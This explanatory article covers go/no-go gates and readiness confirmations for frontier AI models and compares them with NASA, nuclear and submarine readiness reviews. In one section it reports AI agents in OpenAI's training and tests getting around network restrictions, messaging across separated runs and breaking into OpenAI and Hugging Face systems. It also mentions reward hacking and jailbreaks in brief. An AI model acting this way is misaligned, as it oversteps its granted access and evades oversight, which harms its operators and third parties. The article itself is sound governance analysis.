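# Go/no-go decisions and conditional launch agreements in frontier AI development

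## What is decided before a frontier AI model goes ahead

A go/no-go decision is a formal choice, made at a set point in a project, to proceed, proceed with conditions, or not proceed. In AI development, these decisions concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The developer (the company that builds the model) normally makes the decision, which comes up several times in the life of one model. A gate is a point that the project may not pass without a go decision, and a launch condition is anything that must be true before the project passes the gate.

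Many launch conditions depend on people other than those who build the model. For example, a security team may still be fixing vulnerabilities in the training cluster, or an outside laboratory may not have finished its tests. A partner is any team or organisation, inside or outside the developer, whose readiness the launch depends on. A readiness confirmation is a partner's recorded statement that its part is ready, with any exceptions listed. Under a conditional launch agreement, one party may launch only after another has confirmed stated conditions.

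### What the developer is building

A frontier model first learns from a huge amount of text and other data, mostly by predicting what comes next. This stage, called pretraining, produces the model's weights, which are the settings it learns in training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, likens them to a digital brain. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

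The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks, often with software tools, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. Its known weakness is reward hacking. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) explains this as earning the reward in a way the trainers never intended, for instance by cheating on a test.

Capability evaluations test what a model can do, especially what it can do that is dangerous. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an example in which the company tested its model Astra against a hardened browser and operating system, and Astra found unknown flaws and built working attacks from them. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, the published rules on what safeguards dangerous capabilities require and who decides.

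Safeguards are the measures that keep such a capability from doing harm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sorts them into monitoring (detecting bad behaviour and reacting to it), alignment (training the model to behave as intended) and security (limiting what it can reach). Evaluators test safeguards too. In OpenAI's own tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, against 59% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves roughly one request in twelve for other safeguards to catch. A decision to go ahead has to consider both what the model can do and how many harmful requests get past all the safeguards.

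### The incident that moved the decision

Between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) got around network restrictions in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests. They exchanged messages between runs meant to stay separate and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human directed the individual steps. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July, according to a UN scientific panel's findings, summarised in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026).

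A decision about release could not have prevented this, because the harm arose during the developer's own training and testing. The capability evaluation, which is supposed to supply evidence for the go/no-go decision, turned out to need such a decision of its own. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had already committed to pausing the training of powerful models under some conditions, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). After July, both companies actually paused some training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the incident the main turning point in the company's internal governance, ABC Color's *Altman afirma que "sería poco aconsejable" sacar OpenAI a bolsa* (2026) reports. He added that developers should not train a model without a solid safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is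 safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting).

### Six gates

The gates below appear in the order one model reaches them. In practice, gates for different generations overlap. For example, on August 28 OpenAI restarted a large RL run for future versions of Astra while the first version was still waiting for release.

**Start of pretraining.** Almost everything is still reversible at this point. The developer can stop the run and delete the weights, losing only the computing time. But nobody can recall a stolen copy, which is a reason to finish the security work before there is anything worth stealing. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, citing alignment and the security of the model's weights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which argues that the risk of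 losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developer is willing, or required, to hold it back.

**Start of a large RL run.** If the model picks up bad habits as it acts during training, the developer can return to an earlier saved copy of the weights, but it cannot take back what the model did to someone else's computers. Monitoring coverage matters a good deal at this gate. Before the incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier RL runs, which it thought the riskiest, and left some other runs with tools unmonitored. It now requires monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at or above Sol's level, and estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

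**Internal deployment** begins when the developer's own staff and systems start to use the model, often before any public release. The developer can withdraw access quickly, but finding and reversing every change the model made to code and data may take much longer, and a data leak can't be undone. A developer can approve limited internal use, as Anthropic did with one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

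**Use of the model to build its successor.** This is a special case of internal deployment, and arguably the hardest to undo. If a model with a hidden fault writes training code for the next one, or grades its answers, it can pass the fault on, and switching off the older model will not remove it from the newer one. Amodei has proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model may help to advance the next, and Nolan notes that Anthropic's own trial lasts 14 days. The trial exempts work on alignment, security and safety. A critical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt. The objection seems fair, because tools for training a model to behave well can also improve model training in general.

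In a **limited release**, the developer gives access to a chosen group outside the company. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first, then widen access for defensive work. The developer can close the accounts later, but users will still know about any software flaws the model has revealed to them.

**General release.** A developer that offers a model only through its own servers can still add filters, ban users or withdraw the model after release. If it publishes the weights, it can do none of this to copies already downloaded. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points to Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that was found after release to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually pulled but still circulates widely. Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ* quotes Altman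 explaining that OpenAI postponed an open-weight model in July 2025 because it could not get the weights back once they were out.

News reports tend to treat these gates as one. In November 2026, when Anthropic had paused at several of them at once, CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) applied the six weeks to a model's public release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* instead applied the six weeks to the pretraining of the next model, and reported a separate hold, a stop that lasts until stated conditions are met, on the general release of new models. The difference matters because a pause in pretraining does not protect anyone from a model already on sale, and Anthropic had released updated versions of two models on November 9.

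### Whose readiness may matter

| Partner | Gates where it matters most | What "ready" means |
|---|---|---|
| Security staff | All, from pretraining on | Strong protection against theft of the weights; no open route from training and test environments to the internet |
| Safeguards staff | Large RL runs, internal deployment, both releases | Monitoring covers the work and someone answers the alerts; refusals and misuse filters have stood up to attack |
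| Cloud host (the company whose data centres run the model) | Pretraining, large RL runs, both releases | Agreed isolation and access controls are in place, and the host can cut off a run |
| Outside evaluators | Internal deployment, use for a successor, both releases | They have had enough access and time, and have reported what they found |
| Defenders of software | Both releases | They have had warning or early access, and have repaired the worst flaws |
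| Government testers | Both releases | They have finished their national-security tests and the developer has the results |
| Rival developers | Pretraining, large RL runs, use for a successor | They have comparable safeguards, or will hold at the same gate |

Readiness is harder to establish for outside partners than for the developer's own staff, for whom it mostly means finished engineering. Anthropic has hosted embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture. These are outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that developers have given such evaluators less than the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. If so, an evaluator's confirmation is useful only with a list of what the evaluator could not see.

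The United States government tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department. CAISI now has agreements with five developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that it has completed more than 40 evaluations and that developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none. This helps testers see what a model can do, but tells them less about how the version on sale will behave.

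Defenders can hardly prepare for a model they have never used. During its evaluation, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers. Limited release does the same thing on a larger scale, because passing one gate helps a partner prepare for the next. Withholding all access until defenders are ready would therefore defeat its own purpose.

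The table includes rivals because their actions affect what a delay achieves, even though they do no work on the model. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes how, in August 2026, OpenAI was pausing training while Anthropic maintained that its most capable models needed no pause if its safeguards were followed. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since asked for common safety standards so that the more careful companies do not fall behind. The paper *Coordinated Pausing* sets out four ways developers could stop together.

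### Four possible answers

A go decision means that the launch conditions are met and work proceeds. OpenAI made one when it restarted its large reinforcement learning run after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

A conditional go lets the work proceed within limits that stay in force afterwards, such as the narrow access to Astra's advanced cyber functions. It is easy to confuse with a waiver, which is a recorded decision to proceed even though a launch condition has not been met. A reader told only that a model "launched with restrictions" cannot tell which of the two happened.

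A delay with a stated end condition is a temporary no-go decision. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. How useful such a statement is depends on how well others can check it. Anthropic's pretraining delay runs until January, or longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress by then. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders saw neither the original start date nor the work that has to be finished, so Anthropic alone decides what counts as enough progress. The same post concedes that a delay probably did occur, because Anthropic also disclosed one in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

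Cancellation means that the developer gives up the launch and sets no condition for reviving it. Outsiders often cannot tell a cancellation from a delay. In September 2026 OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company's head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". The Associated Press called this a delay in Beaumont's report *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, while Reuters, relaying the Wall Street Journal, wrote that OpenAI was shelving the model. Without a published condition for resuming the launch, either description could be right.

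### Advice and veto

A partner may be able to advise against a launch or to stop it, and only the power to stop it is a veto. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop now belong to different parties. They write that independent evaluators "can look and warn, but not stop". A developer may also just notify a partner, which gives the partner less influence than asking its advice. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay Astra, but this gave the White House no say in the decision.

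In the US, CAISI tests frontier models but can only advise, and other government officials can block a launch without relying on its findings. Neither federal agencies nor developers have any legal duty to heed CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI had apparently tested the model in question only days before it went offline, but its findings seem to have had little influence. In June 2026, Amodei argued for mandatory testing and for a government power to block dangerous models, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). That would connect the power to block a model with the testing, but it would also let an outside body make the final decision about a company's product.

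In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In the passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, he meant that companies should take adequate time over alignment and safeguards and that outside evaluators should confirm that they had. The confirmation is the difficult part, because each extra partner may catch something the developer missed but may also be slow, mistaken or open to pressure. While the developer waits, rivals carry on and defenders go without a tool they could use. The open questions are when a developer's go decision should wait for its partners to confirm that they are ready, and whether a missing confirmation should stop the launch or only count against it.

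## Readiness reviews in spaceflight, nuclear power and submarines

Like some gated steps in AI development, launching a rocket, starting a reactor or taking a submarine to sea may be impossible to undo if it goes wrong. All three industries first collect confirmations from many teams, but they handle objections differently. NASA's managers can overrule an objection in the reviews before a launch, but the final poll usually needs a "go" from everyone. The owner of a new American reactor cannot load fuel without the regulator's approval. In the US Navy, a submarine programme manager may choose only among designs that a separate technical authority accepts.

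### NASA's flight readiness review

NASA buys crewed flights to the International Space Station (ISS) from private companies. NASA's *Crew Transportation System Certification of Flight Readiness Plan* (2022) formally places the burden of proof on the company, which must supply evidence that its spacecraft meets the requirements. NASA decides whether to accept that evidence, and does not certify the flight if the spacecraft falls short.

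The reviews for a routine crew flight usually run in this order:

1. At least four months before launch, the company shows that it has certified anything new about this mission.
2. The ISS programme holds its own readiness review.
3. At the programme's flight readiness review, the company, NASA's engineering offices and the crew's representatives present unfinished work, past faults and the risks they want NASA to accept.
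4. The agency's flight readiness review goes over what remains. NASA's head of space operations chairs it, and the board includes the chief engineer, the chief safety officer, the chief medical officer and the company's own manager.
5. The company leads a launch readiness review, where its managers and NASA's jointly decide whether to proceed.

Each NASA office signs statements about its own part of the work, and these signed statements contribute to a certificate of flight readiness. An office that can't fully support a statement files an exception, which lists the statement, the unfinished work, the risk to the flight and the expected completion date. Every exception must be closed before launch. Finishing the work closes an exception, but the chair can also close one by accepting the risk and leaving the problem unfixed, which is close to a waiver.

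At the end of each review, the chair polls the board. Members speak for their own area but should also comment on other people's. The chair must consider their answers but is not bound by them. A member who disagrees can support the decision anyway or raise a formal dissent. The chair must take a dissent to higher management and present the agreed facts jointly with the dissenter's organisation. A dissenter who is still unhappy can appeal as far as NASA's Administrator. If the chair goes ahead despite the dissent, the dissent stays on the record.

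The objection carries more weight than advice because it reaches people the chair might prefer not to involve, but it isn't a veto. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a single "no-go" from any station can stop a rocket launch. This is broadly true of the launch-day poll, but not of the weeks of reviews before it, when managers make most of the difficult judgements.

### Launch commit criteria and the launch-day poll

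Launch commit criteria are limits on the weather and the state of the equipment. Engineers set them before the countdown starts so that nobody has to negotiate them once the rocket is fuelled. For Artemis II, the crewed flight around the Moon in April 2026, NASA published deliberately conservative weather limits. If the weather team saw a hazard that the limits didn't cover, it told the launch director, who decided whether to launch.

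NASA's *Artemis II Launch Day Updates* (2026) show how a go/no-go criterion works in practice. About an hour and a half before liftoff, the team responsible for public safety had trouble communicating with the flight termination system, which lets engineers destroy a rocket that veers off course. Without assurance that the system would work, the launch was no-go, regardless of how likely the rocket was to veer off course that day. Engineers devised and ran a test, and fifteen minutes after the first report NASA announced that they had solved the problem.

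Applying a written limit still requires someone to judge whether the measurement can be trusted. When a sensor on a battery in the launch abort system showed a higher temperature than expected, engineers believed the sensor was at fault, and the countdown continued.

Thirteen minutes before liftoff, the launch director, Charlie Blackwell-Thompson, polled her team and received a unanimous "go". The countdown then entered its last ten minutes, in which a hold becomes steadily more expensive:

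| When the clock stops | What the team can do |
|---|---|
| At 6 minutes | Hold for as long as the day's launch window allows |
| Between 6 minutes and 1 minute 30 seconds | Hold for up to 3 minutes, or go back to 10 minutes |
| After 1 minute 30 seconds, before the automated launch sequencer takes over | Go back to 10 minutes, if enough of the window remains |
| After the sequencer takes over | End the attempt for that day |

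The rule is even stricter for scientific and other payloads that NASA launches on commercial rockets. Under NASA's *Launch Services Program Pre-Launch Readiness Reviews* (2005), the launch manager takes a final poll about five minutes before launch, and everyone polled must say "go". Once the terminal countdown starts, nobody can waive a mandatory constraint, whereas on commercial crew flights the mission management team can approve waivers to launch commit criteria in real time.

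Unanimity is practical at this stage because the questions are narrow. A weather officer compares a reading with a limit, and the spacecraft's director reports whether the spacecraft is ready. The broader question of whether the design is safe enough should be settled before the launch-day poll, which is poorly suited to answering it.

### Reactors and the regulator's finding

In the United States, a company can obtain a single licence to build and operate a nuclear reactor. The licence lists the inspections, tests and analyses that the finished plant must pass, with acceptance criteria for each. Under section 52.103(g) of the federal nuclear regulations (10 CFR), the company may not load fuel or otherwise operate the plant until an outside regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), finds that the plant meets the criteria.

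Vogtle 3, in Georgia, was the first reactor to pass this gate. The NRC issued its licence in February 2012. On July 29, 2022, the operator, Southern Nuclear, reported that it had completed all 398 items, and the NRC made its finding on August 3. Fuel loading began in October, the chain reaction started in March 2023, and commercial operation began on July 31, 2023.

The NRC could answer on 398 items in five days because Southern Nuclear had been sending in completion notices for years and NRC inspectors had been checking the work on site throughout. In 2021, a special inspection found that the builders hadn't kept the cables of redundant safety systems far enough apart, so one fire or fault might have disabled both. Southern Nuclear had to correct this long before it asked for the final finding.

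The public can also challenge a plant's readiness, though less easily. The NRC must announce the planned fuel loading at least 180 days ahead, and people whom the plant would affect can ask for a hearing. Although the company must prove to the regulator that the plant is ready, people who request a hearing must make an initial showing that the plant doesn't or won't meet a particular criterion.

Some regulators set hold points during a reactor's start-up, which the operator may not pass without their consent. When Ontario Power Generation brought its refurbished Darlington 2 reactor back into service in 2020, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission set four: before loading fuel, before leaving the guaranteed shutdown state, before exceeding 1% of full power and before exceeding 35%. At 1% power, operators can learn things about the reactor that they could not learn by inspecting it cold, while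 the consequences of a mistake are still limited. Developers can limit the release of an AI model for the same reasons.

The US Department of Energy owns many of the nuclear facilities whose safety it oversees. Under its Order 425.1D, hazardous facilities go through two operational readiness reviews, and reviewers may not assess their own work. First, the contractor's team inspects the facility, watches staff carry out procedures and drills, and sorts its findings into those to fix before start-up and those that can wait. The contractor then certifies that it is ready, apart from a short list of open items. A separate department team repeats the review only after this certification.

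### SUBSAFE

The submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep dive on April 10, 1963, killing all 129 people on board. A Navy court of inquiry thought that a pipe joint had probably failed and let seawater into the engine room. The cause is still disputed, but the inquiry found that shipyard workers had tested only some of the brazed joints with ultrasound before the dive. About 14% of those fell below standard, and the workers hadn't tested most of the others.

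Within two months the Navy started SUBSAFE, a certification programme deliberately limited to the parts that keep a submarine watertight and let it return to the surface. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in October 2003 that certification rests on "objective quality evidence", meaning statements of fact about the quality of a part, based on observations, measurements or tests that others can verify. The Navy does not certify work without this evidence, however good the work may be.

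Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, describes the programme's division of power in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). The programme manager controls cost and schedule. The technical authority decides which designs are acceptable, and a separate safety and quality organisation checks that the shipyards have complied. The manager can choose a cheaper design from the acceptable ones but can't approve an unacceptable one, even if the ship is late.

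Sullivan told Congress that the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard and did not have SUBSAFE certification. No certified submarine has been lost in more than sixty years, which is about as good a record as a readiness system can have. The programme does not deserve all the credit, because submarine design, navigation and training improved over the same years.

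Even here, signed evidence was sometimes false. In 2021 Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Washington state, pleaded guilty to fraud. Over decades, she had falsified strength-test results for more than 240 batches of steel used in Navy submarine castings, and her signatures looked no different from those on genuine results.

### Challenger and the burden of proof

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, advised NASA in a teleconference not to launch Challenger the next morning. The presidential commission led by William Rogers later reconstructed the call from testimony.

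The engineers were worried about the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints. Rubber stiffens in the cold, so hot gas might get past a seal before it closed. The worst leak so far had happened on the coldest launch, with the seals at 53°F (12°C). The engineers recommended not launching below that temperature, and the forecast for the night was well below freezing.

Gas had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F, which weakened their evidence, and NASA's managers seized on this. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at NASA's Marshall centre, objected that no launch commit criterion covered the temperature of the joints and that Thiokol was proposing to create one on the eve of a launch. His colleague George Hardy said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice.

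Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, went over their case again until they felt nobody was listening. A senior executive, Jerald Mason, then told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". The four managers decided among themselves. They came back on the line to recommend a launch, and NASA asked for a signed, written recommendation. The next day, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven crew members died.

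Lund's explanation to the commission is probably the most useful part of the record for anyone designing a go/no-go decision. He said, in effect, that Thiokol had always had to prove it was ready to fly, but that night its people were trying to prove that the motor would not work, and they couldn't. With so few cold launches to go on, neither side could have proved much, so whichever side had the burden of proof was bound to lose.

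Existing flight data showed a clearer link between cold and O-ring damage than the discussion suggested. The commission found damage on only three of twenty flights at 66°F or above, but on all four at 63°F or below. The charts used the night before the Challenger launch left out the flights without damage, which hid most of this pattern. Thiokol's signed confirmation to NASA also left out its most important exception, the objection of the company's own engineers, and the top NASA officials who gave the final go never heard about it.

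O-ring erosion had begun years earlier as an anomaly and, according to *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, gradually became an acceptable risk, with every successful flight making the next one feel safer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from the expected standard because nothing terrible has happened yet. In 1985 Marshall formally made the O-rings a constraint on launching, and Mulloy then waived the constraint flight after flight. The same essay reports the physicist Richard Feynman's finding that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at one in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about one in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

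### Columbia

The second shuttle loss followed a similar pattern, this time with foam insulation. The foam had been falling off the external fuel tank since the first flight, although the design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris. In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported foam loss on 65 of the 79 flights for which it had usable pictures. Shuttle managers had come to treat damage from the foam as a maintenance issue to handle between flights.

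In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters on the shuttle Atlantis. NASA's managers assigned a study of the cause but didn't classify the event as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required a formal resolution before the next launch. At the next flight readiness review they accepted an argument that foam posed no new risk to safety. The deadline for the study slipped until after Columbia's planned return, and NASA didn't hold any launch to wait for the findings.

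Columbia lifted off on January 16, 2003, and about 82 seconds later a piece of foam struck its left wing. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing in orbit. Managers didn't pursue the requests, partly because they already believed that foam couldn't do serious harm. The board observed that engineers again had to prove the situation unsafe, when managers should have asked for proof that it was safe. The shuttle broke up on its return on February 1, killing its crew of seven.

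### Starliner

NASA had rewritten much of its review process by the time Boeing's Starliner first carried astronauts, in June 2024. Boeing had to prove readiness, staff could formally raise dissent with more senior managers, and specialists in engineering, safety and health could report risks independently of the programme. Yet *We failed them* (The Space Review, 2026) reports that tests before the first uncrewed flight in 2019 had shown that heat might push the thrusters beyond their qualified limits. Thrusters then failed on both uncrewed flights. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the heating problem, and its later investigation concluded that this decision mischaracterised how serious the risk was.

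Five of Starliner's thrusters failed as it approached the ISS, and for a while it couldn't move forwards. Controllers recovered four of them, and Starliner docked. The investigators thought continuing was the right decision, because backing away or returning straight to Earth could have made the thruster problems worse.

NASA and Boeing then disagreed about the return. In early August 2024, Boeing said publicly that it was still confident Starliner could bring the crew home safely. Boeing chaired the mission management team, but NASA kept the authority over any additional risk to the crew, and its head of space operations had to approve the return. NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty in September and to bring its two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, home later on a SpaceX craft. Another thruster failed during Starliner's descent. The investigators wrote that losing the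 one remaining backup for that direction of control would have killed a crew. NASASpaceflight (2026) reasonably takes this as vindication of the decision to wait.

The decision was right, but by most accounts the process was miserable. Investigators interviewed 66 people, some of whom felt that NASA had to show the spacecraft was unsafe when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. The burden of proof had been reversed, as it was on Challenger and Columbia, even though the rules required evidence of safety. Others described yelling in meetings, and one compared opposing the dominant view to "pushing a rock uphill". Teams complained that they had too little time to study the data. The meetings had no published agenda, so people attended every one in case the return was decided there.

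There were three root causes. NASA began the programme with a hands-off approach and never learned enough about the vehicle. Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate. NASA also wanted two working providers of crew transport, which led it to accept more risk. In the five years before the crewed flight, the programme was six months or less from a scheduled launch date for 41 months, which left little time for problems that needed a year of work.

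The flight is now officially a Type A mishap, NASA's most serious class. Wattles, in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a 'Type A mishap'*, groups it with the shuttle disasters, but the class also includes any accident with more than $2 million in damage, and NASA recently applied it to a wheels-up aircraft landing that hurt nobody. The timing of the label matters more. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety advisory panel, argued that declaring a mishap soon after docking would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide on the return.

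### Whether people use the power to stop

Problems often arise between scheduled reviews, so many industries give every worker stop-work authority, the right to halt a job that looks unsafe. A well-known version is Toyota's andon cord, which any worker on the assembly line can pull. Rosenbacke and colleagues want people who say no in AI companies to have the same protection from punishment as workers who pull the cord. In practice, the cord is gentler than their description of it as something that stops the whole factory. The first pull calls a team leader, and the line stops only if the two of them can't fix the problem before the car leaves the workstation. This makes the cord easier to pull, because asking for help is much easier than stopping a factory.

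Good measurements of how often workers use stop-work authority are scarce. Phillip Ragain and colleagues at the RAD Group, a safety consultancy, surveyed more than 2,600 workers around 2010, mostly in the oil and gas industry. The workers said they stepped in only about 39% of the times they saw something unsafe, and a common reason for staying silent was that the other person might become defensive. The figure is weak evidence, because it relies on workers' recollections and the consultancy sells training in speaking up. If anything, though, the true rate is probably lower, since people tend to overstate their own courage.

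Everyone on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had the authority to stop work. On April 20, 2010, a pressure test gave readings that should have led the crew to conclude that the well wasn't sealed. The crew and the oil company's managers on the rig convinced themselves that the readings had another explanation, so they carried on. Eleven people died in the explosion that night.

An organisation could test its stop authority, for instance with drills in which a junior employee calls a hold and managers have to respond. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a stop authority nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". That seems right. Few of the companies that advertise such an authority publish how often anyone uses it.

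### What AI developers can borrow

The launch-day poll suits AI conditions that have a clear answer, such as whether the monitoring is running, whether someone can cut off the training run, and whether the security team has closed the open route to the internet. A developer could give the people responsible for each condition a veto without inviting long arguments, just as the public-safety team had one on Artemis II. Test scores can also work if the developer sets the pass mark before seeing the result. Astra's refusal rate in OpenAI's jailbreak tests is informative, but it can't serve as a launch condition unless someone decided beforehand what rate was enough.

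Whether a model has learned to behave well only when it believes it is being watched is a question for something like a flight readiness review, with written evidence, listed exceptions and a way for dissent to reach people outside the project. The Challenger record also suggests that the default for inconclusive evidence should be written down beforehand, because in a late meeting the people who want to wait tend to be the ones who must prove their case.

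AI developers have even less failure data than NASA had. Thiokol's engineers could have plotted 24 flights against temperature. There is no comparable record of frontier models causing catastrophes, and one may not exist until it's too late to be useful. Smaller incidents can partly fill the gap, but only if developers treat them as a reason to stop and find the cause, as NASA and Thiokol should have treated O-ring damage. A developer that has launched four models without disaster has some evidence about the risk of launching another, but it will probably overestimate how much.

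Frontier models also lack a fixed design, which is a more awkward problem. Certification for a routine crew flight concentrates on what has changed since the last one, but a new frontier model may differ from its predecessor in ways that nobody chose or can list. A finished model's weights stay fixed until someone trains it further, so a developer could certify one exact version for stated uses, with a stated set of tools, and treat any significant change as grounds for a new review. This would take more work than NASA's method, because each certificate would cover less and expire sooner.

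*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* calls for an independent body with the power to halt progress between levels of capability, and for at least sixty business days of outside testing. It argues that careful sequencing got NASA to the Moon, and claims that no step was skipped and no milestone redefined under schedule pressure. This oversimplifies the history. NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon in 1968 partly because the lunar lander was behind schedule and not ready for testing. Managers changed the sequence, checked the new plan carefully and went ahead. AI developers will also need to change plans, and reviews have to allow for that without letting every change become an exemption.

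No AI regulator resembles the NRC, which has overseen American reactors since 1975 and had inspectors at Vogtle for years before it approved the reactor there. If an advisory office such as CAISI first sees a model a few weeks before release, it couldn't responsibly make a finding like the one for Vogtle 3, even if Congress gave it the legal power. But the Navy and the Department of Energy separated the people who want to proceed from those who check the evidence, and they did so without waiting for an outside regulator. An AI company could do the same now, provided that the checkers don't report to the person responsible for launching on time.

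## Launch conditions in developers' safety frameworks, and who signs

Frontier AI developers have a rough equivalent of NASA's launch commit criteria in their safety frameworks, most of which are based on if-then commitments. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Holden Karnofsky, 2024) gives the basic form: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development if it needs more time to prepare them.

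A commitment to have safeguards in place once a model reaches a certain capability becomes a launch condition when the developer ties it to a gate, such as public release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model that could give novices meaningful help in making a known biological weapon has reached the "High" level. OpenAI may not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

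A gate can still fail to stop a dangerous model. Tests may miss the capability, or the company may interpret "sufficiently" to suit its own needs. The gate may also come too late, as a release gate would have in the Hugging Face incident. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the frameworks share some answers to these problems, including tests designed not to underestimate a model and conditions for halting development.

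OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new legal duties, treats the results of a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools or prompts may later draw more out of it. OpenAI has therefore sometimes treated a model as over a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. This settles in advance how to handle inconclusive evidence, whereas Thiokol's engineers had no such rule on the night before the Challenger launch.

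### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's framework imposes duties at two levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development. At Critical, OpenAI should also halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate for that level. Until Astra, the company had needed to apply only the High rules. In June 2025, as its models approached High in biology, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, expanded testing and added security controls.

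For cybersecurity, either of two abilities makes a model Critical:

- finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, without human help
- planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal.

A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*, presents these as abilities a model must have together. OpenAI's own wording joins them with "or", which makes the threshold easier to cross.

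In early August 2026, internal tests showed that Astra had advanced a long way in coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company held back some work on the model, and from August 7 it monitored all use of Astra with tools. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and are meant to trigger an alert within 30 minutes of anything worrying.

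Under OpenAI's framework, staff write up evaluation results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs more study. A separate Safeguards Report describes the protections staff plan to add.

The group can find the safeguards good enough and recommend deployment, ask for more testing of them, or find them inadequate and recommend an alternative such as a narrower release.

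**Decision.** OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, can approve or reject the group's recommendation, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The group has no vote on the outcome. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, a clause that Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) highlight in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

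On September 1, after further tests, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. Two days later it released the model, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable it had ever broadly deployed. The framework commits OpenAI to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but Stelling and colleagues found no commitment to alert anyone when a model reaches Critical. To its credit, OpenAI did so anyway, early enough to inform people, though two days was hardly enough time for an outsider to check the claim and object.

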